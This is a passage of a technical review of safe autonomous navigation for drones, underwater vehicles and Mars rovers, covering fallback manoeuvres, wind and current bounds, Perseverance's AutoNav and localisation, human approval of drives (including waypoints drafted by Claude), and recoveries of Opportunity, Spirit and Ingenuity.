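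*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the method and tests it on an inverted pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) adds a guarantee that the robot will finish exploring in a finite time. SafeMDP gives a similar guarantee, but not for vehicles that can't stop in every cell. The 2024 method uses a known Lipschitz constant and chooses measurements that help the robot reach its goal. The tests used a simulated car.

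| Method | What engineers must supply | Computing | Tests on real vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASTER | An accurate map of a place where nothing moves | Two path calculations, each usually under 32 ms | Drones at up to 7.8 m/s and a wheeled robot at about 2 m/s |
| gatekeeper | A backup controller, a backup set and a limit on disturbances | Median of 3.4 ms per check in simulation | Quadrotor among obstacles sensed in flight |
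| Reachability | A simple vehicle model and a limit on disturbances | With 100 values per quantity, each extra quantity multiplies the states by 100 | Quadrotor and TurtleBot |
| Predictive control with a terminal set | A terminal set and reliable confidence intervals | A new optimisation at every step | None in the three papers above |

A team that already has a working planner will probably find gatekeeper the easiest method to add, because the team can keep its planner and only has to design a reliable backup. Predictive control is more useful when the main unknown is how the vehicle itself will respond, for example after damage or with a new payload, but the evidence for it is the furthest from a demonstration on a working robot.

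### What to do about unobserved space

Treating unobserved space as an obstacle is safe, but the robot may get stuck where every route passes a blind corner. Treating it as free keeps the robot moving but allows crashes like those in the FASTER corner test.

Treating all unobserved space as blocked, or all of it as free, can also make flights longer. Tordesillas and colleagues compared planners in ten simulated forests. A planner that treated unobserved space as blocked flew 156 metres on average, and one that treated it as free flew 105 metres. Each reached the goal nine times out of ten. FASTER, which uses both assumptions, reached it all ten times and averaged 78 metres.

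A robot can also choose a path that lets it see more. Suppose a drone flies along a wall towards a corner, and an obstacle stands 2 metres past the corner and 1 metre behind the line of the wall. The drone first sees the obstacle from about 3.4 metres away if it keeps half a metre from the wall, and from 6.7 metres away if it keeps 2 metres from the wall. With the braking and delay used earlier, the wider path raises the safe speed from about 5 to 7 m/s, which may more than make up for the longer route.

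*RAPTOR* (2020) uses this effect. Its planner moves the path away from blind corners and turns the drone early to look into the space behind them. In one test, a quadrotor without these precautions turned right and crashed into an obstacle. With them, it took a slightly longer path, detected the obstacle and avoided it.

Space the drone has already checked may not stay free, however, and *DYNUS* (2025) allows for people or vehicles that move into it unpredictably. The drone keeps checking its committed path and switches to the nearest safe alternative if something blocks that path. *SPOT* (2026) plans a backup only after it detects a collision risk or the drone gets stuck. This saves computation, but the drone may not find out that it has no escape until it needs one.

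### Wind

Wind reduces the braking that a drone can count on. Engineers can estimate the reduction by recording how far the drone's measured acceleration differs from what its model predicts. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s², a bound of three standard deviations is 1.2 m/s², which leaves 3.8 m/s² for braking in the worst case. The top speed for a drone that can see 10 metres ahead then falls from 9 to 8 m/s, or to about 7.5 m/s with the 4.26 standard deviations used in the earlier risk budget.

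A long flight log may contain less information about wind than its length suggests. Ten minutes of flight at ten readings per second gives 6,000 readings, but if each gust lasts ten seconds, the log covers only about 60 gusts. Even if none of them exceeded the bound, up to 5% of gusts could still do so, at 95% confidence. Engineers also can't use data from a calm morning to bound the gusts on a windy afternoon.

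Small drones may have to manage with little data and a weak computer. Sinhmar, Greiff and Di Cairano (2024), in *Practical and Safe Navigation Function Based Motion Planning of UAVs*, combine a small set of measurements with assumptions about the model's errors. Their method uses these to adjust the drone's target position so that the drone avoids obstacles and stays within its thrust and tilt limits. They tested it on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor. The guarantee depends on the assumed errors, so the method still needs a cautious bound on them.

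Once engineers have a bound on disturbances, they need to add clearance around the planned path. If gusts can push a drone 30 centimetres off course, 30 centimetres of clearance is enough for the current path. But the next plan starts from the drone's actual position. If the drone has already drifted 30 centimetres towards a wall, a new path from there fails the clearance check, and the drone can get stuck in its backup manoeuvre. Agrawal and colleagues therefore use a larger margin. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) first calculates the backup as a tube that the vehicle won't leave under any disturbance within the bound, and only then considers paths from which the robot would learn more.

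These guarantees don't hold if the wind exceeds the bound. Suppose the drone is flying at 8 m/s and can see 10 metres ahead when a gust pushes it forward with an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², about twice the bound of 1.2 m/s². It can now brake at only 2.5 m/s². If there is an obstacle at the edge of its sight, the drone has 8.4 metres left to brake after the 0.2-second delay, and it hits the obstacle at about 4.7 m/s.

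The drone has a better chance if it detects the stronger wind before it needs to brake. Fisac and Akametalu's software intervenes when new observations reduce confidence in its safety guarantee, or when the vehicle approaches the edge of the safe set. In their experiment, a strong disturbance began during the flight and the quadrotor retreated from it safely. This is good evidence that such a check can work when the vehicle has room to retreat. In a narrow tunnel, a drone might have to slow down or land as soon as the wind approaches the bound.

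### Ocean currents

A torpedo-shaped AUV steers with fins that work only when water flows past them, so if it stops its propeller, it drifts and cannot steer. Its fallback near an obstacle is therefore usually a turn.

Suppose an AUV travels through the water at 1.5 m/s, turns at 6 degrees per second and is heading straight for a wall of ice. In still water, it gets 14 metres closer before it has made the quarter turn needed to stop approaching. If a current of 0.5 m/s pushes it towards the ice, it has to turn about 110 degrees and gets 23 metres closer. The scanning sonar in the earlier example takes 12 seconds per sweep, and the vehicle keeps moving during the sweep, so it needs to detect the wall from at least 32 metres away in still water and 47 metres in the current.

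The solution for the wildfire helicopter also works for the AUV, because the problems are similar. The AUV is safe if it can move away from the ice faster than the current pushes it back. If the current is faster than the vehicle's top speed, no backup set exists near the wall, so planners have to keep the vehicle out of that water.

Currents also change how far an AUV can safely go. Suppose it has energy for 15 hours and a 0.5 m/s current carries it inwards. It covers the ground at 2 m/s on the way in but only 1 m/s on the way out, so it has to turn back after 5 hours, at 36 kilometres. If it turned back after using half its battery, at 54 kilometres, it would run out of energy 27 kilometres from the exit.

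Planners usually have only a forecast of the current on the way back. Forecasters can run an ocean model several times with slightly different starting conditions to produce an *ensemble*, a set of possible currents. A cautious planner tests the route against every member of the ensemble. The table shows an AUV that must travel 30 kilometres home at 1.5 m/s and has energy for 10 hours.

| Opposing current in the forecast | Time to get home | Does it get home? |
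|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 6.0 hours | Yes |
| 0.3 m/s | 6.9 hours | Yes |
| 0.5 m/s | 8.3 hours | Yes |
| 0.9 m/s | 13.9 hours | No |

If the four forecasts are equally likely, the AUV has a 25% chance of being stranded, so a planner with a chance constraint of 5% would reject the trip. Using only the average current of 0.45 m/s hides this risk, because the return time is then 7.9 hours and the trip looks safe.

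The ensemble may be too narrow, because all its members share the same ocean model and any error in it. This is a particular concern under ice shelves, where forecasters have few measurements to correct the model. The AUV can partly check the forecast during the dive by measuring its speed over the seabed with sonar and subtracting its speed through the water. The result is the current at that place and time. If the current is outside the forecast range, the AUV should recalculate its turning point at once, using a wider range of currents for the return. It should not assume the current will stay the same, because a tide may reverse before the vehicle gets back.

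The hardware tests of FASTER, gatekeeper and reachability took place in the air or on dry ground, so a team that wants to use one of these methods under ice should first try the fallback in open water.

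## Deciding how far the robot may go without human approval

A fallback manoeuvre protects a robot for the next few seconds or minutes. Its owners must also decide how far it may travel before a person reviews the results and approves the next stretch. NASA's Perseverance rover is a useful example because JPL engineers have described in detail how they divide each of its drives between people and software.

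### A day's drive on Mars

In spring 2022, Perseverance drove about 5 kilometres across Jezero Crater in 31 sols, or Martian days. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, describe how the team planned the drives:

1. Weeks ahead, planners drew the whole route on images from orbit. They chose 4.8 kilometres of easy ground around a field of sand ripples and rocky outcrops, although the straight line was only 2.4 kilometres. They expected the rover to cover 200 to 250 metres per sol on the long route, but less than 50 on many sols if it crossed the field.
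2. At the start of each planning shift, an analyst looked for faults, wheels off the ground and hazards near the rover, then gave a "Go" or "No-Go" for driving.
3. The rover's human drivers studied images of the nearby ground, for which NASA gives them 3D glasses. They usually chose the exact path for up to the first 30 metres.
4. For the rest of the drive, they set waypoints up to about 120 metres apart. They also drew keep-in zones, which the rover may not leave, and keep-out zones around possible sand traps, sample tubes and other things that the rover's software would not recognise.
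5. They simulated the drive and sent the commands. The rover then had at most about four hours to drive, because its cameras need the Sun high in the sky and its motors need to be warm. After stopping, it sent back images for the next plan.

AutoNav, the rover's self-driving software, chose the path between waypoints. It focuses on local path planning (*Neural Radiance Maps for Extraterrestrial Navigation and Path Planning*, 2026), so the overall route has to come from another source.

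Since October 2023, another program, the On Board Planner, has adjusted the rover's schedule on board. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) explains that the planner uses current conditions and the actual length of each activity, which has cut the rover's idle time.

### How AutoNav checks a path

Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, describe the cycle that AutoNav repeats as the rover drives:

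1. It turns pictures from the stereo cameras into a height map of the surrounding ground.
2. It calculates the tilt and roughness of the ground and gives each cell a cost. A cell that is too steep or inside a forbidden zone gets an infinite cost, and unseen ground costs more than ground known to be flat.
3. It lists the possible paths. The standard set in the researchers' tests combined 14 turns on the spot (including no turn), 11 curves of 3 metres and another 11 curves after those. That makes 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each reaching about 6 metres ahead.
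4. It ranks the paths by driving time, the cost of the ground they cross and the estimated cost of getting from their far end to the goal.
5. Starting with the best-ranked path, it checks at regular intervals whether the rover's body and wheels would be safe.
6. The rover drives only the first metre of the best path that passed, or makes the first 30 degrees of a turn, and the cycle begins again.

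The software for step 5 is ACE, short for Approximate Clearance Evaluation. Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, explain how it tests a single position on the path:

1. It draws a box on the ground for each of the six wheels, large enough to contain the wheel however the suspension moves.
2. It finds the lowest and highest ground in each box.
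3. From these heights, it calculates the worst tilt, suspension angles and body clearance that could occur.
4. It rejects the position if the body could come too close to the ground, if the tilt or a suspension angle could pass its limit, or if the possible heights for any wheel are too far apart.

Suppose the boxes for the three left wheels contain rocks 20 centimetres high, the rest of the ground is level, and the two sides of the rover are 2 metres apart. The left wheels might roll between the rocks, but ACE includes the case where all three are on top, which would tilt the rover sideways by about 6 degrees. To test the clearance, ACE calculates how low the body could sit given the possible wheel heights, then compares the body's lowest point with the highest ground beneath it.

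An exact calculation would be too slow on the rover's computer, which can withstand radiation but has a decades-old design. The worst-case version takes 10 to 20 milliseconds per position. It sometimes rejects safe paths, which Otsu and colleagues accept because a detour is much less serious than collision damage that nobody can repair.

The method is still less cautious than the one on earlier rovers, which treated every obstacle as if it were wider by the rover's radius. Those rovers could not straddle even a low rock, and they often found no path where rocks covered 10% of the ground. In parts of Jezero Crater, rocks cover up to 15–20%. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports that Perseverance crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed.

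In 130 metres of driving on Earth, the test rover's true tilt and clearance stayed within ACE's predicted range 98.74% of the time. Errors in the height map caused the exceptions, the largest of which were about 3 degrees of tilt and 1.2 centimetres of clearance. When the researchers allowed for an extra 15 millimetres of error in the ground heights, the exceptions disappeared. But they tested this margin on the same drives that had revealed the errors, so the result is weaker evidence of how the margin would perform on new ground.

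Like other methods based on terrain shape, ACE can miss slip and soft soil, so the drivers mark sand traps by hand. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) also notes this weakness.

Checking all 1,694 paths would take more than three minutes, so the ranking matters. Abcouwer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which paths ACE would reject, and it was right about 95% of the time on maps held back from training. In their design, ACE still checks every path before the rover drives it, so a wrong prediction wastes time but can't lead to approval of a dangerous path.

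### What the autonomy figures measure

*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav, the rover's self-driving system, evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The previous record for distance evaluated autonomously was 2.4 kilometres, which took Opportunity 14 years. AutoNav's share rose to 94.8% during the 2022 campaign.

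These figures measure how much of the steering AutoNav did, not how many of the decisions it made. The campaign's most important safety decision was probably to go around the ripple field, and people made it weeks before the first drive.

The rover's longest drive without human review was 699.9 metres, over three sols in April 2022. On each of the last two sols, the drivers added waypoints before they had any data from the previous sol's drive. They didn't know where the rover was, so they wrote commands that would work from any point along the earlier plan. Rankin and colleagues estimate that this method can almost double progress when data arrive too late for the day's planning.

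Daily review can be useful even when it rarely stops the rover from driving. The analysts gave only one "No-Go" for driving in the whole campaign, because a software bug had restarted the rover's computer in the middle of a drive and erased some of its stored information. ACE could not have dealt with that, since nothing was wrong with the path.

### Why position error sets the limit

AutoNav measures where rocks are relative to the rover, so the rover can avoid them even when its exact position on Mars is uncertain. But people draw forbidden zones on an orbital map, so the rover has to locate itself on that map to stay out of them.

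Perseverance tracks its position by comparing pictures taken every metre or so, and small errors add up. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 655.8-metre drive over three sols, during which the rover's position uncertainty grew from zero to 32.9 metres, about 5% of the distance. To stay safe, the software enlarges every keep-out zone and shrinks every keep-in zone to match the current uncertainty.

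A corridor between two keep-out zones therefore narrows from both sides:

usable width = width on the map − 2 × position uncertainty

If the uncertainty in the robot's position grows by 5% of the distance driven, and the robot must keep that far from each edge, a corridor 40 metres wide has 30 metres of usable width after a 100-metre drive and 10 metres after 300. After 400 metres it has none, although the ground has not changed.

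This happened on sol 385, the third sol of a weekend plan. The route led between two crater rims, and the drivers had put keep-out zones over both to stop the rover from driving into a crater. After 469.8 metres, the enlarged zones blocked the whole corridor, so AutoNav stopped, as the drivers had expected. They used new images to work out the rover's true position and check where the rims were, and the rover drove 245 metres on the next sol.

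The rover had covered only 14 metres that sol when it stopped, so it lost most of a day's driving. A smaller safety margin would have kept the corridor open, but the rover might then have driven over a rim that it estimated was several metres away.

### Matching the rover's view to an orbital map

Until 2026, only people on Earth could reset the uncertainty, by matching the rover's panoramas to orbital images. Mars Global Localization does this on board. Nash, Dwight and colleagues (2024), in *Censible*, describe the method:

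1. The rover stops and works out which way it is facing, for example from the position of the Sun.
2. It photographs its surroundings, usually with five pairs of stereo images.
3. The software converts these into a view from above, with pixels 25 centimetres wide to match the orbital map.
4. For each pixel in both images, it records whether each of the eight neighbouring pixels is brighter or darker. This pattern changes much less with the lighting than the brightness itself does.
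5. It slides the rover's view across the map and picks the position where the patterns and the ground heights agree best. Searching 30 metres in every direction means comparing 240 × 240 = 57,600 positions.

The researchers tested the method on 264 panoramas from earlier in the mission and compared its positions with those found by human mapping experts. The average error was 0.36 metres and the largest was 1.07 metres. Two older matching methods were wrong by more than 5 metres on over 200 of the panoramas. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) gives the accuracy as about 25 centimetres, which is closer to the most common error than to the average.

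Even a rare bad match would be dangerous, because the software would shrink the forbidden zones while its map showed the rover in the wrong place. None of the 264 attempts had an error above 5 metres, but the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.1%, at 95% confidence.

The computer is another possible source of error. The software runs on a commercial phone processor that Perseverance originally used to communicate with the helicopter Ingenuity, and this processor has no special protection against radiation. The team therefore introduced the system in stages. In early trials on Mars, the rover calculated its position but did not use the result. Repeated calculations differed by a millimetre, and the engineers traced the difference to about 25 damaged bits of memory.

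*A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks that followed. The software avoids the damaged memory and calculates the rover's position at least twice. The main computer accepts the result only if two calculations agree to within 10 centimetres, the correction is not too large and the match is clear enough.

The rover first used the system in regular operations on 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres. The first calculation failed because one of the images was corrupted, but the next two gave identical answers. The rover corrected its estimated position by 1.27 metres and reduced the uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5. In the 40-metre corridor, that would increase the usable width from about 23 metres to 37.

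JPL says that Perseverance can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth, but two weeks after the positioning system's first use, the record for driving without human review was still the 699.9 metres from 2022. The team plans to run the system only once per sol, after all driving, so a 250-metre drive would still build up about 12 metres of uncertainty in the rover's position before the next correction. Knowing its exact position also helps the rover avoid a sand trap only if someone has marked the trap on the map.

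### The drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres using waypoints from a generative AI model. JPL led the demonstration, using Claude, an Anthropic model that can interpret images and text. According to JPL, Claude analysed HiRISE orbital images and slope data from elevation models. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

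| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| First stretch of the drive on 10 December | Human drivers, using images from the rover |
| Waypoints | Claude, with some changes by the human drivers |
| Whether to send the plan | JPL's team, after a simulation |
| Exact path during the autonomous drive | AutoNav, inside the keep-in zones |

The first row comes from NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*, which also explains that AutoNav could choose routes only inside the keep-in zones. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows that AutoNav kept comparing several possible paths within those zones, so the rover still had its usual protection against rocks and steep ground that Claude might have missed.

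The details of what people changed come from Anthropic, which has an interest in making its product look good. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the changes as minor. In one case, ground-level images that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the drivers divided the route there more precisely. This edit may have been small, but it concerned sand, the kind of hazard AutoNav is worst at judging. Anthropic also reports that JPL's engineers estimate Claude could halve route-planning time, but it gives no supporting measurements.

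Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through JPL's *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which describe the rover's condition and behaviour. JPL says they did this to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Such a test can catch a command that the rover could not carry out, but it can't reveal soft sand that is missing from the simulated terrain.

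The two drives show that a general-purpose AI model can draft a route that experts will approve after some changes and that the rover can follow, but they don't show that the experts could safely stop checking. Two successes in two attempts are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence, and that figure applies only to plans that people have corrected. The demonstration also didn't give the rover more freedom. Claude did a job that people normally do on Earth, and the rover drove no farther than it had on many ordinary days in 2022.

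Engineers could learn more, without risking the rover, by having the model plan several hundred past drives and counting how often experts find a dangerous mistake. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of plans contain such a mistake, they would need 299 plans in a row without one.

### Under ice, all approval comes before the dive

People usually approve Perseverance's drives a few hundred metres at a time, but they have to approve an AUV's whole dive under an ice shelf before it begins. When Autosub3 hit the ice, for example, its team could reconsider the risk only after the vehicle had come back.

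An AUV under ice also can't stop and wait for people to tell it where it is, as Perseverance did on sol 385. The approved plan must therefore include a response to every problem the team can foresee. For example, the plan might require the vehicle to turn back if its energy falls below a set level, its position uncertainty passes 500 metres, or it has to avoid the ice three times in an hour.

The corridor formula also applies under water. An AUV with a position error of 0.5% of the distance travelled could be 550 metres off to either side after a round trip of 110 kilometres. If it cannot correct its position, it needs an exit more than 1.1 kilometres wide. The team can shorten the approved distance only by splitting the work into several dives, as the Gothenburg team did with Ran.

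### When a longer leash is justified

The main condition for letting a robot continue without human approval is that it can safely stop or turn back wherever it runs out of acceptable paths. A rover on firm ground, for example, can stop.

The robot should also be able to detect the hazards ahead by itself. AutoNav handles rocks and slopes well, so it made sense to allow long drives on the route around the ripple field. Where the main danger is soft sand, people should approve shorter stretches, even if the rover has driven for kilometres elsewhere without trouble.

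Before the drive, the team can calculate the limit from the rover's position error. Suppose the narrowest gap on the route is 60 metres wide and the rover needs 10 metres of it to manoeuvre. That leaves 25 metres on each side, so the error must stay below 25 metres. If the error grows by 5% of the distance driven, the rover needs a new position fix within 500 metres of the last one.

Some evidence can come only from shorter drives on similar ground. *MLNav* (2022) describes how Perseverance's team ended its first trials of AutoNav with a drive of about 30 metres to a goal they had deliberately placed behind a rock. Eight weeks later, the rover attempted about 85 metres, with people planning the first 15. It drove 320 metres in one sol in February 2022 and set the 699.9-metre record two months later. If a new component proposes the route, a separate check that engineers have already tested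 should still be able to reject it, as ACE can reject AutoNav's candidate paths.

The benefit of letting the robot go farther without approval must also be worth the risk. When data arrive late, a rover that has to wait for approval can lose a whole sol of driving. But if it has reached a rock that scientists want to study for a week, permission to drive farther has no benefit.

Even a robot that meets all these conditions needs regular human review, because ACE's tests could miss gradual damage like the tears in Curiosity's wheels. The team should therefore limit both the time and the distance between inspections, based on how quickly the vehicle could wear out.

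## Detecting trouble and recovering without help

Even a short, carefully reviewed drive can go wrong before the next inspection. The robot's software then has to detect the problem and respond without making it worse. The usual sequence has five steps:

1. Notice the problem, by comparing what the sensors measure with what the commands should have produced.
2. Stop, if stopping is safe.
3. Diagnose the cause.
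4. Choose a recovery, such as backing out, switching to a spare part or turning for home.
5. Resume the mission if the recovery works, or wait for instructions.

A Mars rover can usually leave the last three steps to people on Earth, but a drone in a cave or an AUV under ice has to do every step alone and often can't safely stop.

### How a rover detects slip

A rover that only counts wheel turns can't detect slip, because the wheels turn just as far when they are digging themselves in. It needs a separate measurement of how far its body has moved, which it can get from its cameras:

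slip = 1 − (distance measured by the cameras / distance the wheels should have covered)

In June 2005, Opportunity's wheels turned far enough to drive 25 centimetres, but its cameras measured only 17.1 centimetres of movement. Mars Daily gives this as 32% slip. The engineers had set a limit of 30%, so the rover did not drive the next 25 centimetres.

The camera method is called *visual odometry*. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, describe how it worked on Spirit and Opportunity:

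1. The rover takes a stereo pair of images. The software picks out sharp corners in the scene, such as the edges of stones, and calculates their positions in three dimensions.
2. The rover drives a short distance and takes another pair.
3. The software uses the wheel turns to predict where each corner should now appear, then searches nearby for the real match.
4. It picks a few corners at random, perhaps six, and calculates the movement that would explain their new positions. It repeats this many times and keeps the movement that fits the most corners, which discards bad matches.
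5. It refines the answer, giving more weight to the corners whose positions it can measure most accurately.

On Earth, the researchers drove a test rover 2.45 metres over rocks, with up to 85% slip. After 1.4 metres, the position calculated from the wheels was off by more than 10% of the distance. The error in the position calculated from camera images stayed below 1% for the whole drive. On Mars, the cameras measured movements as small as 2 millimetres and slip as high as 125%, so the rover slid backwards by a quarter of the distance it was trying to cover.

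The method was slow because an update could take up to three minutes on the rovers' 20-megahertz processors. At three minutes each, checks every 60 centimetres would add seven and a half hours to a 90-metre drive. Checks every 5 metres would add 54 minutes, but the wheels could then spin for up to 5 metres before the software detected it.

Bland ground causes a more dangerous problem, because when the software finds too few corners, it keeps the position calculated from the wheels, which amounts to assuming no slip. A missing measurement therefore has to count as a warning. But on Opportunity, the software failed to produce an answer about 5% of the time. If failures were independent, a rule that stopped the rover at the first failure would end about 60% of drives with 18 checks, while stopping after two in a row would end only about 4%. Maimone and colleagues' software let the team set how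 many failures to accept. The human drivers also had to point the cameras at ground with enough detail.

The check worked well in October 2005. According to *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005), Opportunity had orders to drive 45 metres, but the first check, after 5 metres of wheel travel, measured 44.5% slip, above the 40% limit. The rover stopped with its front wheels 4 to 5 centimetres deep. Two sols later, it reversed onto the rock it had come from, with 3–12% slip.

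### Safe mode

If the software can't repair a fault, the robot enters *safe mode*, in which it stops its work, conserves power and waits for instructions. The software may also put the robot in safe mode after an automatic repair, so that people can check the result before the robot resumes work.

Perseverance responded to a radio problem on its own on 30 October 2026. Its main computer checks for a regular signal from the radio that relays data through Mars orbiters. Discover Magazine's *Science on Mars Paused as NASA Investigates Mysterious Issue* reports that after 25 missing signals in a row, or about 100 seconds, the computer switched to the backup radio and put the rover in safe mode, with all non-essential systems off.

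Waiting for 25 missing signals prevents a brief interruption from triggering an unnecessary switch. The delay hardly matters for a parked rover, but a drone flying at 5 m/s would travel half a kilometre in that time, so its software has to act on much weaker evidence.

The switch to the backup radio did not solve the problem. When engineers brought the rover out of safe mode, they found the backup transmitting at only about half its expected power. NASA stopped using both radios as a precaution and communicated with the rover over a slower direct link, according to Techno-Science's *Series of failures on Mars*. Wall (2026) reported in *Trouble at Mars* that the team hoped to restart science by the end of November, but by 30 November NASA had not announced a return to normal operations.

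The software could switch radios without identifying why the first had gone silent. The engineers had time to look for the cause because Perseverance was stable and could still reach Earth. Safe mode doesn't help a robot that is losing power faster than it can recharge or one that has to keep moving to survive.

### Opportunity: five weeks in a ripple

On 26 April 2005, the Mars rover Opportunity was driving backwards across a plain of sand ripples. About 40 metres into a 90-metre drive, its wheels began to slip on a ripple about 30 centimetres high, similar to dozens it had already crossed. JPL's *Rover Team Tests Mars Moves on Earth* explains that the wheels kept turning far enough to cover the remaining 50 metres, while the rover barely moved. It stopped only after it tried to turn at the end of the drive and its sensors showed that it had not turned properly.

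The rover could already measure slip with its cameras, but the team didn't do this on every drive because it took so long. The wheel counts alone gave no sign of trouble. By the time the rover stopped, its wheels were more than 10 centimetres deep, according to JPL's *Looking Back at Purgatory Dune*.

The engineers sent no further wheel commands while they practised on Earth. They first buried a test rover in sand they already had, and it drove out easily even when it had sunk to its belly. This was misleading because the Martian material was finer and stuck to the wheels. The team then mixed more than two tons of new test sand from play sand, clay powder and the diatomaceous earth used in swimming pool filters, and compared how it clung to the test rover's wheels with pictures from Mars. The test rover could still get out of the new sand, but only after spinning its wheels for a while.

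Opportunity began its escape on 13 May and reached firm ground on 4 June. JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Rolls Free on Mars* reports that the rover's wheels turned far enough to drive 192 metres before it gained enough traction to move one metre. This is an average slip of about 99.5%, so the slip limits that protect a rover on a normal drive would have prevented its rescue. Engineers need different limits for a recovery, such as how far the body may sink or tilt. They also need good evidence that spinning the wheels will eventually work. In this case, that evidence came from the test rover.

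After the escape, the team drove cautiously back towards the ripple to study it, and the 25-centimetre drive that ended with 32% slip was part of this approach. Slip checks limited how deep the rover could dig itself in but didn't always keep it out of soft sand. *Mars rover opportunity hits rough sand* (2006) recounts how it got stuck again in 2006, less severely. It was free by 9 June, when JPL published *Opportunity Rolls Free Again (Four Wheels)* (2006).

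### Spirit: under the crust

Spirit's team faced a harder problem in 2009. The rover was driving backwards and dragging its right front wheel, which had failed three years earlier. In April its other wheels broke through a crust into loose sand that filled an old crater about 8 metres wide. The crust had looked like ordinary ground. The team tried a few times over the following days to drive Spirit out, but it sank deeper, so they stopped. NASA's *Spirit Finishes Pre-Winter Drives* (2010) includes the team's log of what happened next.

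In June, the rover used a camera on its arm to photograph its underside, and the pictures showed a rock touching it. The engineers put a similar rock under a test rover in a sloping box of soft soil. They listed 11 manoeuvres, including driving sideways and pivoting around the dead wheel. They tested these separately, then combined them into longer drives. In some tests, the test rover moved about a centimetre for tens of metres of wheel rotation.

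Even a good copy of the ground could not reproduce Martian gravity. The main test rover weighed more on Earth than Spirit did on Mars, so the team added a lighter one and built a computer model to connect the results. In October, the drivers rehearsed from another building, using only the data the test rover sent.

Spirit finally tried to move on 17 November. The table shows some of the attempts.

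| Date | Wheel rotation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2009 | Less than one second | Stopped because the rover's sideways tilt was outside a very tight limit |
| 19 November | 2.5 m | 12 mm forwards and 4 mm down |
| 28 November | 1.4 m | 0.5 mm forwards and 0.5 mm down; the right rear wheel stalled |
| 16 December | 10 m | 2 mm forwards and 4 mm down |
| 14 January 2010 | 30 m | Just over 30 mm backwards and 10 mm up |
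| 16 January | 30 m | About 35 mm backwards and 3 mm up |

On 19 November, the software cancelled the second half of the drive because the rover had moved more than the 1-centimetre limit. Most of that movement was in the direction the team wanted. Tight limits made sense at first because nobody knew how the rover would respond, but they cut short one of the better drives.

In January, the rover drove backwards and swung its wheels from side to side before each step. This pushed the sides of the wheels against the sand, like a swimmer's frog kick, and was the first technique that made the rover climb. The team also considered pushing with the robotic arm, but the arm could supply only about 30 newtons of sideways force, and the rover needed at least several hundred.

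By then winter was approaching, and the solar panels would soon produce too little power for driving. On 26 January, NASA announced that Spirit would become a stationary science platform. The last drives moved it another few tens of centimetres but failed to tilt its panels towards the winter Sun. NASA last heard from the rover in March 2010.

The long preparation may have used up time that Spirit needed later. In August, the team chose to do more tests partly because the rover had plenty of power and no urgent need to reach a winter parking place. But an earlier start might not have saved the rover. The attempts in spring had made it sink, and the second wheel that failed in November might have failed whenever the rover started to drive hard.

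Engineers planned both rescues using test rovers on Earth. Opportunity waited more than two weeks before its first escape drive, and Spirit waited about six months. Neither rover could have done this testing itself, because it had no duplicate to test on and no other way to try a manoeuvre safely.

### Ingenuity: no safe way to stop

A rover that can't measure its movement can stop and wait for help. An aircraft has to control its position and speed even while hovering, so if its navigation fails, it may be unable to hover or land safely. Landing also requires suitable ground. The competition drone that lost track of its position in a featureless corridor hovered until its battery ran out.

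Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled with Perseverance, measured its speed with a downward-looking camera that tracked features on the ground. JPL and AeroVironment, which helped develop it, investigated its last flight. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives this timeline for 18 January 2024:

- The helicopter took off on a short vertical hop, climbed to 12 metres and took pictures.
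- At 19 seconds it began to descend.
- At about 20 seconds, its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track.
- By 32 seconds it was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

The team restored contact the next day. Pictures that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

The investigators think one of several possible explanations is the most likely. The helicopter was flying over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples, but its designers had built the navigation system for flat ground covered in pebbles. Without enough features, the system misjudged the helicopter's speed, and it landed while moving sideways too fast. The impact on the slope made it tip suddenly, which overloaded the spinning blades and snapped all four. The vibration then tore off the rest of one blade and caused a surge in power demand that cut communications. According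 to SpaceNews, Håvard Grip, the chief pilot for the first half of the mission, said steep local slopes may also have contributed to the navigation failure.

Even a brief loss of camera data can leave a Mars helicopter metres off course. Suppose the helicopter has to rely on its motion sensors for 12 seconds, and they misjudge its tilt by one degree. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 m/s², so a sideways acceleration of about 0.06 m/s² goes undetected. After 12 seconds, the helicopter is moving sideways at almost 0.8 m/s and has drifted nearly 5 metres, while its software calculates that it is descending straight down. These figures are illustrative and do not reconstruct Ingenuity's flight.

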